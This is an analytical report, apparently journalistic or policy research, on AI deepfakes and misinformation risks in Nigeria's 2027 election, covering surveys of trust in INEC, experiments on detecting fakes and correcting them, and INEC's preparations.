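TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it’s unprepared* (2026) reports that 53.3% of respondents said they compare political claims with other news sources, and 20.9% said they search online for confirmation. About 12% said they do not verify political information before accepting or sharing it. The true figure is probably higher, because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

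TechCabal notes that 12% could represent millions of voters. On a register of 100 million, it would be 12 million if the 829 respondents resemble the people on the register. Neither SBM's summary nor TechCabal's article explains how the firm chose the respondents.

If SBM chose its 829 respondents at random, with everyone equally likely to be selected, the margin of error for the social media figure would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. If it recruited people online or in busy parts of cities, heavy users of social media would be over-represented, and the margin of error would not account for that. The survey also has no respondents from 28 of the 36 states, or 29 if the capital was one of its eight locations.

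Afrobarometer, a research network that runs surveys across Africa, used a nationally representative sample in Nigeria in 2024. Its Nigerian partner, NOIPolls, interviewed 1,600 adults that June and July. Afrobarometer's *Nigeria Round 10 summary of results* describes them as a stratified probability sample, which means the researchers divided the country into parts and selected people at random within each one. The margin of error was 2.5 points.

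In the South East, 82.5% of SBM's respondents relied mainly on social media and 42.7% did not verify political information, yet only 38.9% were highly concerned about AI, which SBM calls a paradox. These percentages fit a group of about 103 people (85, 44 and 40 respondents, respectively). That is one-eighth of the sample, which suggests that SBM surveyed only one of the region's five states.

If the group was that small, the margin of error for its level of concern would be more than nine points even with random selection. The gap between 38.9% and the overall 66.5% is too wide to be chance alone, but it may exist only in one state or a few neighbourhoods there. The same 44 people would make up almost half of all the respondents who don't verify. Outside the South East, the share who don't verify would be under 8%, so the overall 12% depends heavily on how many people SBM surveyed in the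 South East.

SBM's summary also overstates this result. It calls the South East "a zone where almost no one cross-checks what they read", but by its own figures 42.7% of respondents there skip verification. TechCabal quotes the report as describing an "essentially uninterrupted pipeline" from AI content to mass belief. SBM measured where people get their news and whether they check it. The results give reason to think fakes could spread, but SBM did not test whether anyone believed one.

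The published results include no figure for how many respondents had seen an AI fake or felt able to spot one. The closest Nigerian evidence in Dubawa's review is a study in Benin City in which most residents knew about deepfake technology and disliked it, though knowing that deepfakes exist is much easier than recognising one.

Public worry is a poor substitute for those missing figures. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,000 adults in the United States about the 2024 election. Four in five were worried to some degree about AI's role in misinformation, and their worry was linked more closely to following the news, especially on television, than to using AI tools. If Nigerians are similar, INEC's own warnings will raise concern whatever happens to the number of fakes.

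When SBM also asked about foreign influence, the United States came first, with 35.7%, and China second, with 11%. A further 11.9% answered "Dollar". SBM added these to the American and British answers and concluded that Anglo-American influence made up more than half of the concerns. These are perceptions, not evidence that any government is running an operation in Nigeria.

### Trust in INEC

Whether voters would believe INEC when it called something fake depends partly on how much they trust it. *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026) compares 37 countries using Afrobarometer's surveys from 2024 and 2025. Only 16% of Nigerians trusted INEC "somewhat" or "a lot", while 83% trusted it "just a little" or not at all. Only Comoros had less trust in its election commission. The average across the countries was 38%, with 28%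 in Ghana, 31% in South Africa, 41% in Uganda and 46% in Malawi.

Nigerians judged the 2023 election itself less harshly, with 43% considering it largely free and fair. Some evidently accepted the election but distrusted the commission that ran it.

Trust in INEC was low before most of the recorded AI fakes appeared. In an Afrobarometer survey before the 2023 election, only 23% of Nigerians said they trusted it. That fell to 16% by mid-2024, after the failed uploads and the court cases over them. The surveys don't separate the causes, but the sequence fits Daily Trust's worry that INEC might blame AI for damage it did itself.

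Yiaga Africa has asked Nigerians whether they have confidence in INEC ahead of the 2027 elections. In early December 2025, 45% were confident and 34% were not, according to allAfrica's *New Survey Says More Nigerians Intend to Vote in 2027, Fear Insecurity*. The confident share was still 45% in the second round, but Yiaga Africa reported in October that it had fallen to 34% by September 2026.

| Survey | Date | Measure | Share |
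|---|---|---|---|
| Afrobarometer | 2022 | Trust INEC somewhat or a lot | 23% |
| Malephane and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Trust INEC somewhat or a lot | 16% |
| Yiaga Africa, first round, in allAfrica | December 2025 | Confident in INEC | 45% |
| Yiaga Africa, third round | September 2026 | Confident in INEC | 34% |

Afrobarometer and Yiaga Africa measured opinion differently, so their results don't necessarily show that support for INEC tripled between 2024 and 2025. Afrobarometer counts people who trust INEC "just a little" as distrustful, but they might still express confidence in the coming election. Afrobarometer also interviews people in person, whereas Yiaga Africa reached most of its respondents by telephone. Comparing surveys only within each series is safer, and both series show a decline.

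Yiaga Africa's September sample had 2,470 people, of whom 404 gave face-to-face interviews, mostly in rural areas. Those interviews can't account for the whole fall. If the 2,066 telephone respondents had still been 45% confident, the total would have been about 37.6% even if none of the other 404 had any confidence in INEC. (This assumes that Yiaga Africa did not reweight the answers.)

The survey came before the scandal over AI-generated photographs in the voters' register, which broke in October. A November poll published by the campaign group CAPPA measured trust in the electoral process as a whole at 36.9% (Olabiyi, 2026, *88% of Nigerians fear electoral violence ahead of 2027 polls*). Because the poll didn't ask about INEC specifically, it doesn't show whether the scandal further reduced confidence in INEC.

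Confidence in INEC is also partisan. Yiaga Africa found that people who approved of the government's performance were more likely to trust INEC, and that 62% in the South East lacked confidence in it. If INEC labels a damaging video of the president fake, the voters most likely to believe INEC may be those who already support him.

More people, 49%, trusted the election technology, including the accreditation devices and IReV. INEC may therefore convince more sceptics by linking to the original result sheet than by issuing a denial, although half the country does not trust the technology either. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would be useful to do so before January.

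Distrust has not so far reduced people's stated intention to vote. Between Yiaga Africa's second and third rounds, the share who were likely to vote rose from 73% to 84%, even as confidence in INEC fell. The share who were "very likely" to vote slipped from 48% to 47%, so the added intention to vote is weak. Across the 38 countries in Afrobarometer's data, only 3% of people who had not voted said it was because they distrusted their electoral commission or the process, while 30% said they were not registered. INEC has warned that deepfakes could keep voters at home, but these answers suggest that a general loss of trust would reduce turnout less than a specific lie about where or when to vote.

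Violence may keep more people away from the polls. In Yiaga Africa's survey, 61% feared that it could prevent them from voting, and CAPPA found that 87.8% feared electoral violence. Yet when Afrobarometer asked Nigerians whether they had feared becoming victims themselves during the last campaign, only 23% answered "somewhat" or "a lot". People report far more worry when asked about a danger in general than when asked about their own experience, which is another reason to be careful with SBM's 66.5%.

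### Trust in the news

Nigerians who follow the news online seem to trust it much more than they trust INEC. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, found in 2025 that 68% of its Nigerian respondents trusted most news, the highest share in 48 markets, according to its author for Nigeria, Tolulope Adeyemo. MediaCareerNG's *Platforms, creators and AI are changing how Africa gets its news* reports that the figure was again 68% in 2026, when the global average was 37%.

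These respondents are not typical Nigerians. Reuters Institute's *Country and market data* describes a survey conducted in English, with the Nigerian sample limited to people aged 18 to 50, which leaves out older voters and people who speak only Hausa. The survey also often reaches younger and richer people where fewer have internet access. Comparing the 68% directly with Afrobarometer's 16% therefore doesn't show how much more credible journalists are than INEC.

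The sample is closer to the audience for fakes on X and TikTok, and 59% of respondents shared news through social media, messaging or email. High trust in news can help a respected broadcaster's correction spread, but it also gives forgers a reason to copy that broadcaster's logo. The fake report about soldiers guarding cattle imitated a television news bulletin.

### Elections in other countries

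Examples of AI fakes in African elections are easier to find than counts of them. Dubawa describes notable use of deepfakes, networks of automated accounts and manipulated media in Ghana's 2024 election, but it doesn't give the share of misinformation that involved any of them. A campaign can make notable use of deepfakes and still spread far more lies by other means.

The most serious complaints about recent African elections have been about governments. Malephane and colleagues describe heavy manipulation in Cameroon and Guinea in late 2025 and the jailing of opposition leaders in Tanzania and Uganda, but they do not mention AI in their account of these elections. High trust in an election commission does not prove that an election will be honest. About a year before Tanzania's disputed vote of October 2025, trust in its commission was 79%, the highest of all 37 countries.

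Some fact-checkers outside Africa have published figures on AI fakes, and Nigerian organisations could do the same. *Annual Review 2025*, from the British organisation Full Fact, records four fact-checks with suspected AI involvement in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. The increase is large enough to suggest that AI fakes became more common in the material Full Fact sees. However, neither month fell in a British general election campaign, and calculating the share of fact-checks that involved suspected AI would also require the total number for each month.

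In Pakistan, the fact-checking project iVerify examined 1,026 potentially false claims between December 2023 and November 2025 and investigated 513 of them in depth, according to the newspaper Dawn. If 50 of the claims had involved AI and iVerify had investigated all 50 in depth, AI's share would be about 5% of the claims examined but about 10% of those investigated. Anyone calculating AI's share in Nigeria would need to state which kind of total they used.

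The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, followed four European elections and found AI to be a defining feature of all of them. It thinks these campaigns worked less through single spectacular fakes than through a combination of methods, including AI, opaque political advertising, coordinated accounts and foreign influence. A count of deepfakes would miss the use of AI to write posts or run fake accounts.

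Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence from 2024 in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that the large effects on votes many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They argue that changing votes on a large scale is difficult with any technology, and that a fake first has to reach people who are open to changing their minds. According to TechCabal, SBM's report also notes that researchers have found little evidence that AI content alone changes votes, but warns that such content can undermine trust and make genuine evidence easier to dismiss.

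Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025 about elections held in 2024. The sharp rise that Full Fact reported came later, and the tools have improved a great deal since. Their arguments about persuasion are still relevant because they don't depend on the quality of the fakes, but their evidence on how widely campaigns used AI is out of date.

Slovakia's 2023 election is the usual example of a deepfake that may have changed a result. Two days before the vote, during a legal blackout on election reporting, a fake recording appeared in which the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election. He had led in the polls but lost, and some commentators called it the first election swung by deepfakes. The timing makes an effect possible, but the loss of a poll lead isn't enough to show one, because voters also change their minds for other reasons.

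AI fakes would have to change far more votes to reverse a presidential result than a state one. Tinubu beat Atiku by 1.8 million votes in 2023, so about 900,000 Tinubu voters would have had to switch to Atiku for him to finish ahead. The most-viewed fake in Dubawa's review had 871,000 views. Even if each view had come from a different Tinubu voter and all of them had switched to Atiku, Tinubu would still have won narrowly. In Osun's election this August, about 33,000 switches would have been enough, and a few hundred can be enough for a state assembly seat.

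The test of a fabricated result's effect is whether the losing side accepts the outcome. In an Afrobarometer survey taken before the 2023 election, and so before the result uploads failed, 78% of Nigerians said losers should accept defeat and cooperate with the government.

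## Experiments on detecting fakes, believing them and correcting them

Experiments can show how a fake affects the people who see it, which counts of fakes and surveys of worry can't. Researchers randomly assign people to see a fake, a genuine clip or a warning, and then compare the groups. Most participants so far have been Americans or Europeans filling in online surveys. Researchers have tested fact-checks on Nigerians and a deepfake of politicians on Kenyans, but nobody seems to have run an experiment with a fabricated Nigerian election result.

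### How well people spot current fakes

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, found that viewers caught 52.6% of videos made by current AI generators and recognised 76.0% of genuine ones. They used seven generators to make 2,420 clips, each showing one person speaking, and added 271 genuine clips. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound.

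The students could distinguish fakes from genuine clips to some extent, but not reliably. They called 52.6% of the fakes fake, compared with 24% of the genuine clips. The paper describes 52.6% as barely above chance, but this understates their performance, because if they had seen no difference, they would have called only about 24% of the fakes fake. They did better with older deepfakes, catching about 70% in one collection and 75% in another.

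Results also varied a lot between generators. The students caught about three-quarters of the clips from two commercial systems, Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6, but only 25% of those that the open-source model LTX 2.3 had animated from a still image. They wrongly called nearly the same share of real footage fake (24%), so they could not tell these LTX clips from genuine video. A forger using this method needs only one picture of a politician.

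Most election fakes have sound, which gives viewers more clues. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants correctly judged 86% of genuine videos, 83% of deepfakes voiced by an actor and 72% of those with synthetic speech. Voice cloning has improved since, so 72% is probably too high for today's clones. Nigerians may be better at spotting fakes of a voice they hear every day, and a mispronounced "Lagos" helped expose one of the fake Tinubu voiceovers in 2024.

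Results for still images depend heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. *What you see is not what you get anymore* reviews a test in which 50,444 people recognised 76% of synthetic photographs and 74% of authentic ones, and another in which 3,002 people in several countries scored slightly below 50%. In a third, participants got 48.2% of faces right without training and 59% after seeing examples of typical flaws.

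Outside a laboratory, many people don't look for flaws. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on X about an AI-generated recording that circulated in Sudan. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source. Many people rejected the fake, mostly because it clashed with their politics. This is observational evidence from one case, but it suggests that such people would also reject a genuine recording that clashed with their politics.

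### How well detection software does

Shykula and colleagues also ran nine published detectors on their clips. They measured how often a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. The nine detectors scored between 76 and 94 on an older collection of deepfakes, but only between 44 and 70 on the new clips.

Some detectors did much worse than guessing on particular generators. One scored 13.6 on clips from Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real video, yet people found the Grok clips among the easiest to spot. The three best detectors scored 80 to 84 on the LTX clips that had fooled the students. Because people and detectors fail on different fakes, fact-checkers have good reason to check videos by eye as well as with software.

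Detectors can catch up with new video generators if their developers train them on the right clips. When the researchers retrained one detector on clips from a single recent generator, HunyuanVideo, its score rose from 66.5 to 96.8 on Grok and from 76.6 to 95.6 on Google's Veo 3.1. Training it on LTX clips instead lowered its average score. Developers can't easily know in advance which clips will work for a future generator.

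All nine detectors were research models trained on face manipulations from 2019, so their failure doesn't show how well commercial services such as Hiya and Attestiv, which Dubawa has used, detect current fakes. The study also tested them only on high-definition clips, and a video forwarded through several WhatsApp groups has usually lost much of that detail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists false alarms on genuine phone footage as a known weakness of detectors, which is a particular problem in an election where voters' phones may supply the best evidence.

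There is less evidence on voices. The company Resemble AI tested its own detector on 10,240 audio samples for *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) and found that accuracy varied by less than two percentage points with the speaker's region, age or gender. But the regions were 30 American states, so the results don't show how well the detector works on English spoken in Kano or Enugu.

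*Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026), which introduces a test for fake speech in South-East Asian languages, notes that existing fraud-detection systems are mostly built around English. There seems to be no published test of a voice detector on Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Nigerian-accented English. Without one, a low authenticity score for a Hausa voice note could mean either that the recording is fake or that the detector works poorly on Hausa. The best available safeguard is Dubawa's approach of also testing genuine speeches by the same politician.

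### Why most flagged clips may be genuine

When fakes are rare, even a good detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose 2% of 1,000 political clips are fake, and a detector is right 90% of the time on both real and fake clips. It would correctly flag 18 fakes but wrongly flag 98 real clips.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Genuine clips | 98 | 882 | 980 |
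| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged clips are fake, or about 16%. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of clips that are fake, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers detectors that catch 70% or 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine clips. If 2% of clips were fake, about 22% and 27% of the clips they flagged would be fake, respectively. Even the 70% detector's flags would therefore be right more often than those of the detector in the table, because it wrongly flags half as many genuine clips. If the students in the DF26 test had judged the same 1,000 clips, only about 4% of those they called fake would have been fake.

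The 2% is an assumption, since nobody knows the true share in Nigeria, and it applies only to someone who scans everything. A fact-checker usually tests a clip that already looks suspicious. If half of such clips are fake, 90% of the clips the same detector flags will be fake. The software is therefore much more useful for examining one disputed recording than for automatically labelling everything Nigerians post on election night.

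The same arithmetic helps explain the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a recording's credibility as the probability that it is genuine, given how common people believe fakes to be. If the detector that catches 70% of fakes does not flag a genuine clip, a viewer who thinks 2% of clips are fake should be 99% sure that the clip is real, but one who thinks half are fake should be only 76% sure. A warning that exaggerates the number of fakes would therefore make even people who reason perfectly trust genuine evidence less.

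### Whether deepfakes persuade more than other falsehoods

Early research found deepfakes no more deceptive than other fake news. Two experiments with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020 compared deepfakes with other fake news and negative campaign advertisements. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the deepfakes made people think worse of the politician, but so did the other fake news and the advertisements.

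A later experiment, reported in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), had a different result. It tested fakes about sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people and found that the videos substantially damaged reputations, whereas text-only versions did not. Better technology or the choice of scandals may explain some of the difference from 2020. The scoping review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* also describes two experiments in which participants found a false message more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text, with or without a photograph. On balance, the newer evidence supports INEC's concern about video more than the first studies did.

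In experiments in the United States and the Netherlands, deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised they were fake, according to PsyPost, a website that covers psychology research. The videos used voice actors and had visible glitches. If the finding holds in Nigeria, the many clips that people share as obvious jokes may still make viewers respect their targets somewhat less.

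*Making Sense of AI-Generated Disinformation* (Wack and Prochaska, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which took place in Kenya. The researchers showed 7,000 people an AI-generated clip in which presidential candidates discussed a fictitious corruption scheme, and varied the comments that appeared with it. Comments that ignored the fakery lowered support for the politician, and sceptical comments restored some of it. People also dismissed a fake more readily when it targeted a candidate they supported.

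Nigerians often receive political clips in WhatsApp groups, where the first replies come from people they know. The Kenyan result suggests that those replies could affect how much damage a fake does, and that one relative who doubts the clip may help even if no fact-checker ever sees it. But groups of like-minded supporters are the least likely to include anyone who doubts a fake about their opponents.

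Deepfakes can harm institutions as well as candidates, although the effect varies by country. *False failures, real distrust* tested a deepfake about an infrastructure failure on about 300 people in the United States and about 300 in Singapore. Average distrust of the government was 3.48 among Americans who saw it and 3.19 among those who did not, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In Singapore the figures were 2.46 and 2.51, so the fake had no measurable effect. A fake video of IReV crashing would be a similar attack. Nigerians' low trust in INEC could make them more likely to believe the video, or it could limit the damage because there is little trust left to lose.

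### The liar's dividend in experiments

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, run between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

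The lie worked against written reports. Compared with no response, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In one experiment, 44% of people who had read about a scandal opposed the politician when there was no response, compared with 32% to 34% after either lie. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

The lie mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found a benefit, the November 2022 test of the version that blamed opponents. By then, far more participants had heard of deepfakes than in the first experiment, and an election had just taken place. Either could explain the change, or it could be chance. In another experiment by the same researchers, fact-checking removed the liar's gain.

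A newer experiment found a clear effect for video, but it compared the lie with an apology, which makes the lie look more effective. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale, those who read the false claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07, while those who read the apology rated it at 2.97 and 3.01.

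The lie made people more likely to think the video was fake, but by the researchers' analysis, this accounted for only 0.20 points of the overall 1.22-point gap. The apology admitted the misconduct, and that admission may itself have lowered the ratings. The experiment shows that lying can work better than confessing, but it doesn't show that lying works better than staying silent.

Neither team tested audio-only recordings or photographs of result sheets. Both matter in Nigeria, where a phone call supposedly featuring Obi is still in dispute and a party coalition called genuine Anambra result sheets fake. People may trust a voice note less than a video, so a false denial could work better against it, but that is a guess. The American results suggest that voters' own videos of a count would be harder to discredit with a false denial than a written report of it.

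### What a general warning does

In its speeches, INEC tells voters that AI can clone voices and fabricate videos. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a very similar message on Americans in 2020. They told participants that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

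In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils before conventional cancer treatment. Half saw a genuine recording and half a deepfake of it, and half of each group saw the warning. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the genuine video, so it made people more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart.

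The second experiment used real footage from 2002 of the Republican politician Mitt Romney promising to protect abortion rights, an unusual position for his party. Among 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican, the warning raised the deepfake rating by 0.26 points. It also made them 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, even though they had just watched him do so.

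Such a warning does more harm when most clips are genuine. It increased the share of people who called the genuine Romney clip fake by 10.4 points, and the essential-oils deepfake by 11.2 points. If the same effects applied to 1,000 clips of which 20 were fake, the warning would lead a viewer to reject about two more fakes and about 100 more genuine clips.

Ternovski and colleagues caution that some information about deepfakes may not have this effect. The warning in their study appeared directly above the video, whereas a Nigerian might hear about one of Amupitan's speeches weeks before seeing a suspicious clip. The researchers did not test whether the suspicion lasts. People have also heard much more about deepfakes since 2020, so they may learn little from another warning.

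In a later experiment, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed 275 Americans a video in which an invented local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). A control group, who watched a version with noise covering the confession, gave him −0.29.

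| Average guilt rating | No warning | "Be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | "This video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the genuine confession. The general warning reduced the guilt rating by 1.41 points for the deepfake and 0.69 for the genuine video. A larger effect on the fake would be useful, but each group had only about 40 people, and the difference could easily be chance. Oddly, the general warning made people rely on the video less without making them more likely to say it was fake.

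Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. Their experiment is too small to justify such a firm rule on its own, but other evidence supports the concern. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested three existing ways of fighting misinformation on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. People believed fewer false claims but also became more sceptical of true ones.

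This finding is awkward for INEC because its September warning may have made some Nigerians more careful with fakes, but may also have given them a reason to doubt genuine recordings and INEC's own announcements. Amupitan's later view that awareness is not enough is easier to defend than a campaign that only repeats that deepfakes exist.

### Warnings about one clip, and labels

A warning that identifies a particular video as fake works better, but the video still influences some people. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 75 Americans watched the bribery deepfake after reading that it was fake. Of the 52 who accepted this, 28 still relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty. In a British experiment with a different deepfake, a specific warning reduced the share who believed the accusation because of the video from 87.5% to 56.0%.

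The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have treated a fake confession as a clue in a story, because the scenarios were fictional. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 1,250 people in Britain and a different accusation. In its video, an AI-generated witness claimed to have seen a politician flee a car crash. Viewers who read a specific warning thought the politician was less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who had never seen the video did.

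The witness spoke with a British accent in one version and an Indian accent in the other. British participants found the Indian-accented fake more reliable and were less likely to think it was a deepfake. The researchers suggest that flaws in a synthetic voice are harder to notice in an unfamiliar accent, though the evidence is tentative. If they are right, a cloned Yoruba-accented voice might deceive listeners in Sokoto more easily than in Ibadan.

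Wrongly labelling a genuine video as a deepfake also does harm. Of the Americans who saw the genuine bribery confession without a warning, 89.7% judged the official guilty because of it, compared with 65.8% of those whom the researchers had falsely told it was a deepfake. An election commission that made the same mistake would help a guilty politician avoid blame.

Labels that mention only the use of AI are weaker still. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written arguments about public policy, telling some readers that an AI model had produced them and others that a human expert had. The AI label did not make the arguments less persuasive. This makes sense, because a good argument is just as good if a machine wrote it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a fabricated quotation. Clark and Lewandowsky cite another study in which AI labels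 reduced belief in online content but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. For a fake result sheet, labelling it as false matters much more than labelling it as AI-generated.

### Teaching people specific tricks

Warning people about particular methods and showing them examples may avoid some of the damage that general warnings do. In an article for The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes an experiment in which both written information and an interactive game improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Psychologists call this inoculation, because people meet a weakened form of the deception before the real one. Training produced a similar gain in the test with faces, but such lessons become less useful when new generators no longer make the old mistakes.

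It may be better to teach people about misinformation tactics, which change less than visual flaws do. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) has a title that describes the result INEC would want, but its stress test with 2,000 AI-written claims used simulated evaluators, which are a poor substitute for Nigerian voters.

More relevant evidence may come from Kenya. Arbuzova, Berlin and Olofsgård registered an experiment in August with about 5,000 urban Kenyans aged 18 to 40 (*Russian Disinformation in Kenya*, 2026). They plan to test which types of warning help people identify and resist misleading posts, but have not published results.

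INEC's December warning about false voice notes that announce a moved polling unit is closer to this approach than its September address was, because it describes a specific trick and concerns a fact that voters can check. A message could go further by playing a short example and then telling people where to find the official list of polling units. Nobody has tested such a message on Nigerian voters, so its advantage over a general warning is plausible but unproven.

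### Whether corrections work

The best evidence that includes Nigerians is encouraging. Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). Reading a fact-check reduced belief in the falsehood by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the falsehood had raised it by less than 0.07 points. Most of the corrections still had a detectable effect more than two weeks later, and the results varied surprisingly little between countries.

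Corrections also seem to help against deepfakes. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the reputational harm from fake scandal videos. The sceptical comments in the Kenyan experiment had some of the same effect without a professional fact-checker.

Results from a real election are less impressive. *Combatting rumors around the French election* tested fact-checks of rumours from a French presidential campaign. The fact-checks reduced belief in the rumours much less among French participants than among Americans, who had less at stake. Supporters of Emmanuel Macron also changed their minds more than supporters of Marine Le Pen. Displaying the logos of several newsrooms that agreed with a fact-check did not seem to make it more effective. INEC and its partners should not assume that adding several logos to a denial will persuade people who already distrust them.

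On WhatsApp, it is also hard to get a correction to the people who need it. Researchers in South Africa worked with Africa Check to send participants fact-checks over the app for six months, because the effect of a single correction often fades within weeks. They found that sustained exposure could help people resist misinformation. That approach suits a long campaign, but it is too late to run a six-month programme before 16 January. On election night, the effect of a correction only needs to last a few hours, but the correction has to arrive quickly.

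### From an online survey to election night in Nigeria

In an experiment, researchers put the correction on participants' screens, but many Nigerians who see a fabricated result will never see the denial. Porter and Wood's averages give a rough idea of how many would need to see it. If a falsehood raises belief by 0.07 points and a fact-check lowers it by 0.59, the correction has to reach about 12% of those who saw the falsehood (0.07 ÷ 0.59) to cancel its effect on average belief. That sounds achievable, but it would leave the beliefs of the rest unchanged.

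The 0.07 also comes from falsehoods that people saw once in a survey, with no friends repeating them. A supporter who receives the same false total from five groups after hours of waiting may become much more certain of it. But survey participants have to look at the fake, whereas a busy person might scroll past it, so it is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate the danger.

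The fact-checks in these studies could also tell people what was true. But at 10 p.m. on election night, INEC may be able to say only that it has not declared a result, which is much less satisfying than a figure.

Who issues a correction matters too. Clark and Lewandowsky's warnings seemed to come from a social media platform, and they suggest testing whether people respond differently to warnings from a government or an independent fact-checker. In Nigeria, where confidence in INEC is low, a correction might work better from a trusted local broadcaster or the losing party's own agent than from INEC. A small experiment with Nigerian voters could compare these sources in a few days.

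These studies measured averages, while unrest may depend on a small minority. A rise of 0.07 on a five-point scale could mean that almost everyone moved slightly, or that fewer than one person in 50 moved from complete disbelief to complete belief and nobody else moved. In a large city, the second pattern could put thousands of people on the streets. None of these experiments measured whether people would protest, attack a collation centre or reject a declared result, and no researcher could ethically release a false result on election night to find out.

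## What INEC, the law and the platforms are doing

INEC has about six weeks before the presidential vote, and no experiment on Nigerian voters has tested which kind of correction works best. It has tried out some of its countermeasures with real officials and devices, but has only mentioned others in speeches. The technology companies' promises vary in the same way.

### The five-point approach

Amupitan's September address contained five proposals, according to Arise News. The table gives INEC's progress on each up to early December.

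| Proposal | What INEC has done | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Plan technology and public communication together | Explained the electronic result sheet and offline uploads to the press before the mock election | Partly in use |
| Answer falsehoods within the same news cycle | Given its AI division the job of tackling manipulated content | Announced |
| Tell the public about known weaknesses in advance | Admitted that ward, local government and state forms will not be online in 2027 | Partly in use |
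| Work with media scholars, fact-checkers and platforms | Joined forums in October and November and proposed a coalition | Meetings held, coalition only proposed |
| Keep investing in media literacy | Invited scholars to join it in research and training | Announced |

INEC's record gives a rough idea of how fast it can respond. In February it took four days to explain the disputed sheet from Kwali, because it had to question the presiding officer and find the ward form. In April it denied within a day that Amupitan had a personal X account, which required little more than his word. The Kwali explanation was the better response because anyone could compare it with the sheet on IReV.

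Both cases came before the September address. On 3 December INEC accused the website neis.ng of carrying fake results from the mock election of 28 November. The site may have posted them late, or INEC may have responded earlier, but if neither happened, the response took five days, much longer than a typical news cycle.

Telling people about weaknesses in advance is the most unusual of the five proposals, but INEC keeps reverting to guarantees. Oketola told ThisDay that under Amupitan "a repeat of the 2023 glitch will not happen". Ugwu (2026), in *INEC rules out inaccurate IReV uploads, sets mock vote for late November*, reported a similar promise from Amupitan himself about inaccurate results on the portal. After such promises, a stall like the one in Osun would look like deceit even if the cause was a technical fault. INEC would be safer publishing a list of the areas with no network and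 a forecast of how many sheets will be on IReV by 9 p.m. and by midnight.

Press reports can make the message even less clear. In October the newspaper The Sun wrote that Amupitan had ruled out electronic transmission of results because the law did not support it. Section 60(3) makes electronic transmission compulsory, so he was probably talking about electronic collation. Someone who read only that article would expect no uploads on election night and might mistake a genuine result sheet on IReV for a forgery.

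### Whether the technology audit has taken place

Reports of the audit contradict each other. On 16 July Amupitan met the British High Commissioner, Richard Montgomery, in Abuja. ThisDay quoted Amupitan as saying that INEC had "undertaken comprehensive reviews" of its cybersecurity, data systems, disaster recovery and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its faults. African Examiner's *NEC Considers Mock Presidential Poll Before 2027 Election* (2026) covered the same meeting and reported that INEC was still considering a comprehensive audit.

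In September Amupitan described the audit as under way. INEC may have finished some internal reviews by July and then begun a broader exercise, which would reconcile all three accounts. It has not explained the discrepancy, and in its statements it has not named an outside auditor or any fault that the reviews found.

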